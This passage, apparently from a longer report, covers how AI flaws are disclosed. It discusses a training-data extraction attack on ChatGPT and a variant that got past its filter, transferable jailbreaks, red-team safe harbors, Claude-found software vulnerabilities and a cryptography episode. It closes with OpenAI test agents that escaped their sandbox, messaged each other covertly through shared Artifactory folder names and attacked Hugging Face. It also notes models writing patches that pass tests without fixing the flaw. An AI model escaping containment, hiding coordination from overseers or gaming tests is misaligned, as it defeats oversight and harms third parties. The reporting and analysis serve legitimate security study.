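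*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* warned that OpenAI could easily stop this attack without fixing the flaw, and used SQL injection to illustrate the difference. A firewall that rejects any request containing the command to delete a table stops one attack, but the program behind it is still vulnerable to other injections. Similarly, OpenAI could train ChatGPT to refuse to repeat a word forever, but the model would still have memorised its training data, and another request might extract it.

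404 Media's *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused the request when journalists tried the attack. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* still reports some success with a version of the model on Microsoft's cloud service. According to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, OpenAI had added a filter for prompts that repeated a single token, but Dropbox's engineers found in a routine security review that a variation on the attack got past it. They extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Nasr and colleagues had thought the attack was specific to GPT-3.5.

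Dropbox reported the flaws to OpenAI in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed them, made further changes and let Dropbox publish before the end of the disclosure period it had requested. Within about two months of academic researchers publishing an attack, practitioners responsible for a real product had extended it and got the maker to respond. Dropbox had not received the draft, so its work depended on the attack being published.

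Google's later models had a milder form of the same weakness. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), a paper on getting past safety filters, cites a test of Gemini 1.5 Pro by Nasr's team. In 44% of 3,750 attempts, the model stopped repeating and wrote something else, but only 0.35% of the tokens it then wrote were copied from training data. In the strongest version of the attack on ChatGPT, the team had found that more than 5% of the output was copied. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but extracting data from Gemini was clearly much less practical.

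Poor communication between rivals doesn't seem to explain this, because Nasr, Carlini and several of their co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, so people at Google knew about the attack before OpenAI did. Better reporting wouldn't have helped much if nobody knew how to train a large model that doesn't memorise some of its data.

### One jailbreak, several companies

In July 2023, the month Nasr noticed ChatGPT's behaviour, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The jailbreak they had developed on open-weight models also worked, to varying degrees, on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Zou and a co-author, Matt Fredrikson, later helped build Gray Swan.

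Zou and colleagues told the companies about the flaw before publishing and expected them to block the examples in the paper. They published the full method, with code, without waiting for a general fix. They reasoned that the technique was simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the academic literature, and that any determined group would have found it eventually.

The table compares the two disclosures with the messaging app:

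| Assumption | Messaging app | ChatGPT's training data | Transferable jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maker to tell | Yes | OpenAI, at first | Several rivals, and everyone running an open-weight model |
| The maker can reproduce it | Every time | Yes, with enough attempts | Yes, at rates that differ between models |
| The maker can fix it | Yes | It can block known versions | It can block known versions |
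| A deadline helps | Yes | It gave OpenAI time to add a filter | Very little |

Both decisions were defensible. The attack on ChatGPT required no technical skill, so it was worth giving OpenAI time to block it before the publicity. Waiting 90 days to publish the jailbreak would have achieved less, because a general defence wasn't going to arrive in that time and would not have reached people who had already downloaded open-weight models. The argument that others would have found the jailbreak is less convincing as a reason to release working code, because code saves attackers effort even when the idea is already known. However, releasing the code also lets defenders test their models.

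Reporting a flaw takes more work when many products share it. *FLARE-AI* notes that companies don't pass reports on to one another by default, so a researcher with a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to find five reporting channels and fill in five different forms.

Ordinary software can have this problem too. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other systems. By late November 2026, fixes were available for the five flaws the firm had publicly identified, while many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. The process is slow, but coordinated disclosure still suits the software around a model, even when it doesn't suit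 the model, because each flaw is in a particular program that somebody can correct.

When nobody can patch a flaw, the remaining option is to restrict access to the model, and someone other than the developer may make that decision. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon jailbroke Anthropic's Fable model and used it to find software weaknesses. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a report that Amazon's chief executive met White House officials soon afterwards, and that the officials decided to stop companies and individuals from using the model. Coordinated disclosure has no step for such a decision. Researchers may hesitate to report a flaw if the result could be that all users lose the model, rather than that the flaw is repaired.

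### The dispute over CVE numbers

A CVE number lets whoever finds a flaw, the product's maker and everyone who runs the product refer to the same problem. Other catalogues add the affected products, the type of mistake that caused the flaw and a severity score. A company can then check automatically whether it runs any of the affected products. AI researchers and security specialists disagree about whether flaws in models belong in this system.

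The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues wrote that MITRE, which manages the programme, recognised only two CVEs for machine learning systems, one for the Proofpoint email filter and one for a flaw that let an attacker run code through a language model. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but the flaw didn't get a CVE.

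Cattell and colleagues think most model flaws fit the catalogue badly. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report that it missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the developer should add them to the training data. A report is valuable if it describes an easy way to get any email past the filter. But a developer may consider some other mistakes unacceptable even once. Someone therefore has to judge how much each report matters, whereas an engineer can check whether a photo crashes an app.

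Bias is even harder to report. Suppose a developer advertises a model as unbiased and an auditor confirms it, but a user then finds that the model is unfair to a group the auditor didn't test. The affected people need to know, yet there may be no attacker and no breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The user's evidence might also be a misleading selection of the model's ordinary mistakes. The developer could reject a valid report by claiming this, citing statistics that outsiders can't check.

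Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system, coordinated flaw disclosure, which was partly tested at the 2024 DEF CON event. Reports would be judged against the developer's description of its model, as they were at that event. Software would check whether a reported flaw can be reproduced, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Accepted reports would go into a new catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures.

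One objection is that developers would write the standard they are judged by, so a company that promised almost nothing would have almost no flaws. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent this by extending a model's scope to common uses that its developer didn't foresee, so a company couldn't ignore medical questions if many of its users asked them. This makes the panel very important, but it can do little if companies don't accept its rulings.

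Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to join cyber red teaming, and they reject the idea of separate institutions. They suggest borrowing a distinction from security, where the CWE catalogue lists general types of weakness, such as SQL injection, and CVE entries record particular cases in particular products. An unpatchable weakness in AI models could be treated as a type, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. They would also involve more organisations in some disclosures.

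Separating types of flaw from individual cases works well for the attack on ChatGPT. The type would be the release of memorised text when a model stops following its instructions, and the original attack and Dropbox's variation would be two cases, each with its own repair. The distinction also fits the CVEs for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which covered what a prompt injection could do in those products. It works less well for jailbreaks, because people can reword them endlessly and a catalogue with an entry for every wording would be useless. An entry is also of little use to customers who can't see which version of a model they are using or install a patch themselves.

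The sensible boundary is probably between flaws that help an attacker and flaws that don't. The CVE system can handle the first group when the flaw is in a specific product, and the people who defend company networks already read it. Other flaws, such as inventing laws or treating left-handed people unfairly, need a different kind of record. The lack of an agreed way to classify these flaws is not a strong argument against recording them, since the CVE catalogue began in 1999 and its companion list of weakness types was formally established only in the mid-2000s.

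### Protecting the people who report

A researcher who knows where to send a report may still be afraid to do the research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. The terms are meant to stop misuse, but a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will write hate speech breaks the same rule as someone who wants hate speech. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

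Under the proposal, companies would offer both a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. The technical safe harbor would protect their accounts, because a researcher whose account is closed can't continue even if nobody sues. Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who counts as a researcher, or give people a transparent way to appeal a suspension.

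Longpre and colleagues also describe less visible effects of the current rules. Some researchers study milder problems because these are less likely to get them into trouble. Others share findings only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that people who knew someone at OpenAI got into its research access programmes more easily. These observations come from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, so they show what worried this group in 2024 but not how common the problems were.

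The main difficulty with a safe harbor is that a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Advance approval by a university or nonprofit addresses this, but it favours people with institutional connections, which many of the best jailbreakers lack. Letting people appeal a suspension is fairer to hobbyists, but it doesn't prevent the suspension, and someone at the company has to read the appeals. A company would probably need both advance approval and appeals.

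American anti-hacking law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged". This policy guides federal prosecutors, but it doesn't change the law, prevent a company from suing or give anyone their account back. It also defines good-faith research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it is less clear whether it covers a researcher who tests a chatbot for bias. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to extend the same protection to safety research.

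### A shared form

In 2025 Longpre and others expanded these ideas in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for a standard report for AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a way to distribute each report to everyone it affects. Sinha and colleagues' objection to separate institutions applies to the last proposal if it means creating a new centre. CERT already coordinates reports that involve many software makers, and a new organisation would have to earn the trust that CERT has built over decades.

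*FLARE-AI*, published in June 2026 by a team that Longpre co-led, tries to connect existing organisations instead. The team compared 12 channels for reporting flaws or incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's bounty form had seven fields, and MITRE ATLAS's form had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed, and even more didn't know of security coordinators such as CERT and CISA.

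The companies' own reporting channels are also narrower than a researcher might expect. The bounty programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are for vulnerabilities. OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content. Google recognises four categories of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts only three, and reports of forbidden content have to go elsewhere. A researcher may therefore have to decide whether a jailbreak is a security problem or a content problem before anyone at the company sees it.

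The team responded with an open-source form. The reporter answers a few questions to classify the flaw, then sees only the relevant fields. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and CERT. People who file reports asked for a short form, while people who receive them asked for more detail, such as whether the reporter had used Claude through Anthropic's website or inside another company's product.

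Child safety experts raised the more serious problem that researchers may be committing a crime if they save a model's sexual images of children as evidence, because possessing such images is illegal whatever the reason. Only one of the 12 existing channels gave guidance about this. The new form gives some too.

A shared channel therefore exists, at least as a working demonstration, and organisations have committed to receiving reports. It can spare researchers a lot of repeated work, but it can't make a company respond. A report sent to five companies at once also gives staff at all five the details of an attack that still works.

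### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security firm Cathedral and the AI lab Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether a test had followed the rules. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems during a test under Anthropic's disclosure programme, which authorises outsiders to look for flaws.

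The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for tasks such as sales and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, Anthropic's source code or its model weights (the parameters of its trained models).

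*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives the most detailed account of the dispute. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the other companies' products. It accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, following best practice for security research.

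The four assumptions of coordinated disclosure held up well here. The software had identifiable makers, and Cathedral notified both them and Anthropic. Anthropic switched the products off until their makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. Cathedral didn't name the products publicly. It reported the flaws in early October at the earliest, and the story appeared on 26 October, so the process took less than four weeks. None of the difficulties with statistical flaws arose, because the agents had attacked ordinary business software.

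The two companies disagreed about permission instead. Anthropic can authorise tests of its own systems, but it can't waive another company's legal rights, and a flaw in a supplier's product may be on the supplier's servers. It's unclear whether this was the problem, because the press accounts don't identify the rule Cathedral allegedly broke or mention any legal action. But the case exposes a gap in the safe harbor proposal, which protects researchers who follow a company's disclosure policy. If the company also decides whether they followed it, researchers can lose their protection when they are in a dispute with the company, which is when they need it.

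Cathedral's claim about minimal access is equally hard to assess. A tester can usually prove that a system is open by retrieving one harmless record. Cathedral's agents reached several kinds of sensitive information. This may have been necessary to show how far an attacker could get, or it may have been more than the test required. A complete log of the agents' actions would help settle this and would also address Anthropic's complaint about undisclosed activity. It is reasonable to expect firms that test with AI agents to keep such a log and include it with their reports.

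Both companies also had reasons to describe the test in their own favour. Anthropic wanted to reassure its customers. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral sells security tools to the government and has contracts with at least three federal agencies. An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. Such comments are good publicity for a new security company, regardless of what it earned from the bounty programme.

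Alex Stamos, now chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Post's invitation. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. In his view, connections to other companies' software are a risk for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed them better. A tester who breaks the rules can still be right about a flaw, and Anthropic blocked the route Cathedral had used while still objecting to how Cathedral had found it.

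## AI models that find software vulnerabilities

In March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, by then a researcher at Anthropic, told a conference of security practitioners that Claude had found serious flaws in software that people had been testing for decades. After years of hackers showing AI labs how models fail, a lab was now showing hackers that its model could do some of their work. Anthropic soon had more flaws to report than people could check or fix.

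### Five flaws or 22

At [un]prompted, an AI security conference in San Francisco, Carlini gave the example of a heap buffer overflow that Claude Code had found in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. This kind of bug lets data spill past the end of the memory reserved for it. The flaw had been in the kernel's file-sharing code since 2003, and an attacker could exploit it over a network. "I have never found one of these in my life before," Carlini said, according to Michael Lynch's write-up, *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

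Accounts of the talk differ on the number of kernel flaws. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) gives Carlini's total as five, but an attendee, wkandek, wrote down 22. The attendee probably mixed up two projects, because *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini co-wrote, reports that Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

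Anthropic's (2026) list of CVEs for Claude's findings included two kernel flaws on 2 November. Both let someone who already has access to a machine gain more control over it, and neither is the file-sharing flaw from the talk. The list omits flaws whose disclosure period hasn't ended, so the count of five kernel flaws could be correct, but the list doesn't confirm it.

Carlini also had hundreds of kernel crashes that might be vulnerabilities, but no person had checked them yet. The same lack of human review later delayed Anthropic's much larger programme.

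Practitioners took the talk seriously, and Carlini explained the work to them again in April, in Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026). According to wkandek, Carlini thought Claude was already better than he was at finding bugs and would be better than any human within a year.

### Where the two groups meet

Volunteers from other security events run the [un]prompted conference, and Gadi Evron, who heads the security company Knostic, chaired the selection of talks for the March event. In its call for talks, [un]prompted (2025) addressed practitioners from security managers to low-level researchers and promised to "take AI back from the marketers". It ruled out sales pitches and purely theoretical attacks. According to wkandek, more than 700 people attended and over 1,500 watched online.

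Alignment research barely appeared at the March conference catalogued in *[un]prompted Conference* (2026). Most of the roughly 50 talks were about protecting AI agents or using them to find flaws. Two talks came closest to alignment. Both were about looking inside a model, one to detect attacks on agents and the other to find hidden changes that weaken its refusals. The call for talks had also invited work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, but none of the titles mentions it.

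For the second event, in October, [un]prompted (2026) asked for ways to detect deception or "busted alignment" inside a model before it produces bad output. The call shows only what the organisers want, but it presents an alignment problem as something a security team might have to monitor. Reviewers first scored proposals without knowing who had sent them. Technical depth and quality of evidence each counted for 40% of the score, and relevance to practitioners and novelty for 10% each. Experiments on current models could do well under these rules, but the more speculative arguments on the Alignment Forum would probably fail.

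Stanford's conference gave more attention to alignment. Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026* (2026) describes a new annual meeting for academics and industry practitioners that covers the year's most important results. A committee chose the three-day June programme, and the organisers invite speaker nominations for the next conference.

The programme from Stanford Security Lab (2026) has two sessions on safety. Giles Edkins and Joe Needham, from the alignment training programme MATS, presented evidence that models often detect when they are being tested. Owain Evans spoke about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Milad Nasr presented *The Attacker Moves Second* on the first day, shortly before a keynote by Johann Rehberger, who also chaired Carlini's session on the last day.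 Security practitioners and alignment researchers therefore spoke at the same event, but it isn't clear from the programme whether either group changed its work afterwards.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws before attackers do. 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security, and that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Nvidia joined. OpenAI announced a similar effort, Project Daybreak, in June.

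Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities and reports what it finds under coordinated disclosure. When Claude finds a possible vulnerability, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the people who maintain the project's code. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic also promises to label reports that originated with AI, suggest a patch where it can, and agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports.

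Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. For each finding, it posts a hash, a short string computed from the details, but keeps the details secret. Once it releases them, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the posted one. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the details since posting the hash, but not that the flaw is real. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than when it posted the hash.

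The company's dashboard gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hadn't reported many more because it lacked the capacity. Delays usually come from the software's maker, but here the finder had become slow too. A disclosure deadline starts when the maintainer gets the report, so no deadline limits how long Anthropic can hold a confirmed flaw before reporting it.

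Almost two-thirds of the reports went out without being checked by the outside firms, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic says in its policy that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. That promise was reasonable for a small programme but is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

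Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the project since April to check Anthropic's claims. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 of them new since September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the rest of Garrity's breakdown. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers and had yet to report 193. It had marked 1,654 entries as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

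Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 patches for the same date. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that this larger number includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while Garrity used the status in the ledger.

The choice of total matters even more. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but most of those candidates had never reached anyone who could fix them. Of the roughly 5,100 flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed about 4% by Garrity's count and 12% by Anthropic's. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to an open-source security mailing list, gives an earlier figure of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, on 22 May. By Anthropic's measure, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled while the number of reports tripled. That is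 slow progress, but Garrity's phrase "staggering failure" overstates the problem.

Garrity has better grounds for questioning Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. The rate covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the candidates. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. In an analysis that Cornelißen mentions, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

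Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful disclosure programme would also produce a low number, since attackers should have little chance to exploit a flaw that Anthropic reports privately and the maintainer fixes. We therefore can't tell from it whether the flaws would have been useful to attackers. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products at the end of its post. He also notes that the public ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and quietly fix in their own software.

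VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November, nearly twice the roughly 48,000 published in all of 2025. Anthropic's programme accounted for 442 of the 2026 CVEs, or about 0.5%. Nearly all of the increase came from elsewhere, so maintainers would have a backlog even if the programme stopped.

### What the reports cost maintainers

In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans a project and sends the results to maintainers who have signed up, who then check the findings themselves.

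Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine still needed a decision. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what Cornelißen quotes as an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. For those flaws, the project has effectively gone back to full disclosure, which hackers once practised because companies ignored private reports.

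The results were much better for radare2, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work. In *Myths in R2Land*, its maintainer, pancake (2026), describes receiving 372 well-written reports with steps for reproducing the crashes, and finding no false positives. OpenAI's programme had led to fixes earlier in the year, so the second model found many flaws that the first had missed.

Pancake maintains more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, and the project's rules call for fixing and publishing any known flaw within 24 hours. Fixing one flaw a day would take just over a year. According to pancake, more than 100 Mozilla developers worked for about two months on the Firefox release that fixed 271 of Mythos's findings. A model that is very useful to a company can therefore overwhelm a volunteer, even if every report is correct.

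Using AI to write the patches doesn't remove the bottleneck either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without breaking anything else, and few patches passed. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Still, someone who knows the code has to review each patch, and a volunteer project may have only one such person.

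Some security veterans had expected the labs to oversimplify their story. Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, met other specialists near Washington two weeks after Glasswing began. He warned that claims from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can get ahead of reality, because people in security love a story in which the fire department rescues everyone from "a flaming pile of broken stuff" (Goldman, 2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*). He also pointed out that current benchmarks mostly measure how well AI systems perform security tasks and reveal little about how secure the systems themselves are.

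### Shorter deadlines for busier people

A week after Garrity's post, Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time. Its 90-day deadline will drop to 30 or 45 days in January 2027. It will also call in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30, and publish technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. The new timelines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

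Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed that people fix flaws at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and that neither assumption still holds. The study of AI-written patches and pancake's 372 reports both suggest that fixing flaws still depends heavily on people.

Anthropic's second point is stronger, and some of the evidence for it comes from its critic, Garrity. Garrity's comparison shows that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in early September to well over 1,600 in November, which Garrity attributes to other people finding and fixing flaws that are still pending. The jump may partly reflect Anthropic's practice of updating the ledger in large, infrequent batches. But if models do keep finding the same flaws, a flaw that once stayed secret for 90 days may now stay secret for only a few weeks, and a long deadline mainly protects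 attackers who have also found it.

Anthropic didn't meet its own earlier deadline. When it announced the change, it still hadn't published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days before, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. This was considerate, since some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. It also shows that a finder with thousands of reports has trouble making a credible threat to publish. Project Zero could enforce its deadlines partly because its targets were mostly companies with paid staff. Publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws in a hobbyist's project would pressure someone who has no more time to give.

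### Write-ups as training data

Patrick Fussell, who leads simulated attacks on clients at IBM X-Force, argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that any blog post, tool or conference recording about an attack can end up in a model's training data. This gives hackers who taught themselves from public write-ups another reason to hesitate before publishing their own work.

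Turning a write-up into a working attack used to take skill. A beginner had to set up a lab, practise and work through failures, which gave defenders time to prepare. Fussell thinks a model trained on the write-ups now does much of that work for the attacker, so publishing them helps criminals sooner and also helps less skilled criminals.

Fussell expects advanced work to move to invitation-only channels. Fussell sees early signs of this in speakers who describe a technique without releasing the code and in tools that go only to known testers. Beginners would find the field harder to enter, and companies that build their defences from public research would need private partnerships. In return, techniques would keep working for longer and professionals would regain their lead over everyone else, which Fussell considers a benefit. IBM sells the services of such professionals.

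The argument is plausible, but Fussell doesn't measure how much a new write-up adds to what a model can already do. In Carlini's example, Claude found the 2003 kernel flaw without a write-up of it, since nobody was known to have noticed the flaw before. Keeping new write-ups private might delay the spread of a new technique, but it can't remove decades of older write-ups from the training data or stop a model from finding flaws by reading code.

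Sharing findings only in private channels would also exclude people who don't work in security. Safety researchers learned about prompt injection largely because Riley Goodside, Simon Willison and Rehberger wrote about it publicly, and few of those researchers would have belonged to a private channel for hackers.

Fussell wants hackers to think about their audience before they publish. MIRI adopted a similar habit in 2018, though it worried about speeding up AI research, while Fussell worries about arming criminals. The custom of open sharing continues. The organisers of [un]prompted publish talk recordings and slides, and told October's speakers to settle any objections from their employers before submitting a proposal.

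### The cryptography findings

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that the company's researchers discovered with Mythos Preview. One exploits a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improves on earlier attacks on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed the new capability. The internet is moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers, and Green hoped that public attacks would show which of these problems deserve confidence.

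While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet today, and they told the US government. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week, and that officials and the labs then coordinated their statements. Readers of LessWrong were already discussing the danger. *Some background on the possibility of an impending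 cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026), posted there the day before the government's announcement, explains that nobody has proved the mathematical problems behind encryption to be hard.

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the two companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm. They have restricted access to the findings, won't publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

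*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, especially when defenders need time, but that nobody should slow down the research itself. Mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few AI labs, so slowing legitimate research would leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. Shafi Goldwasser shared the 2012 Turing Award for foundational work on cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography.

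The labs cite Goldwasser in their statement, and both agree that the research should continue, but they draw on different norms about who should examine the results. Goldwasser relies on academic cryptography's tradition, dating back to Kerckhoffs, that a system earns trust by surviving open attack and independent review. The labs endorse that tradition as a reason to test cryptography, but they report the weaknesses privately without setting a date for publishing them, which is only the first half of coordinated disclosure. Goldwasser wants cryptography researchers involved alongside the labs and security agencies, while the labs mention consulting only the government. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

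There is a good case for withholding the details. A bank can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing how its current cryptography can be broken, whereas a maintainer has to know what causes a crash to fix it. Publishing the methods now would therefore help attackers much more than the bank. Withholding the names of the affected algorithms is harder to justify, because an organisation with hundreds of systems needs those names to decide which systems to move first.

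The secrecy also fits poorly with Anthropic's argument, made less than three weeks earlier, that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Two labs had just separately found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography, although they don't say whether they found the same ones. Anthropic's disclosure policy does allow more time for flaws that require changes to a technical standard, and replacing the internet's cryptography takes years. But in the meantime, the labs could still make themselves accountable by publishing hashes of their findings, as Anthropic does in its ledger. Cryptographers could later check what the labs had known in December 2026, and attackers would learn nothing from the hashes now.

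## The OpenAI–Hugging Face break-in, as told to security and alignment audiences

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Security practitioners and alignment researchers largely agree on what happened but disagree about what kind of failure it was.

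### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working attack that uses it. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. The instructions allowed the agent to use only the known vulnerability. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking.

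Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing copies of software packages, but they all shared one installation of it. One agent noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it put a request for help in a folder name. Others found the request and replied the same way.

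About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

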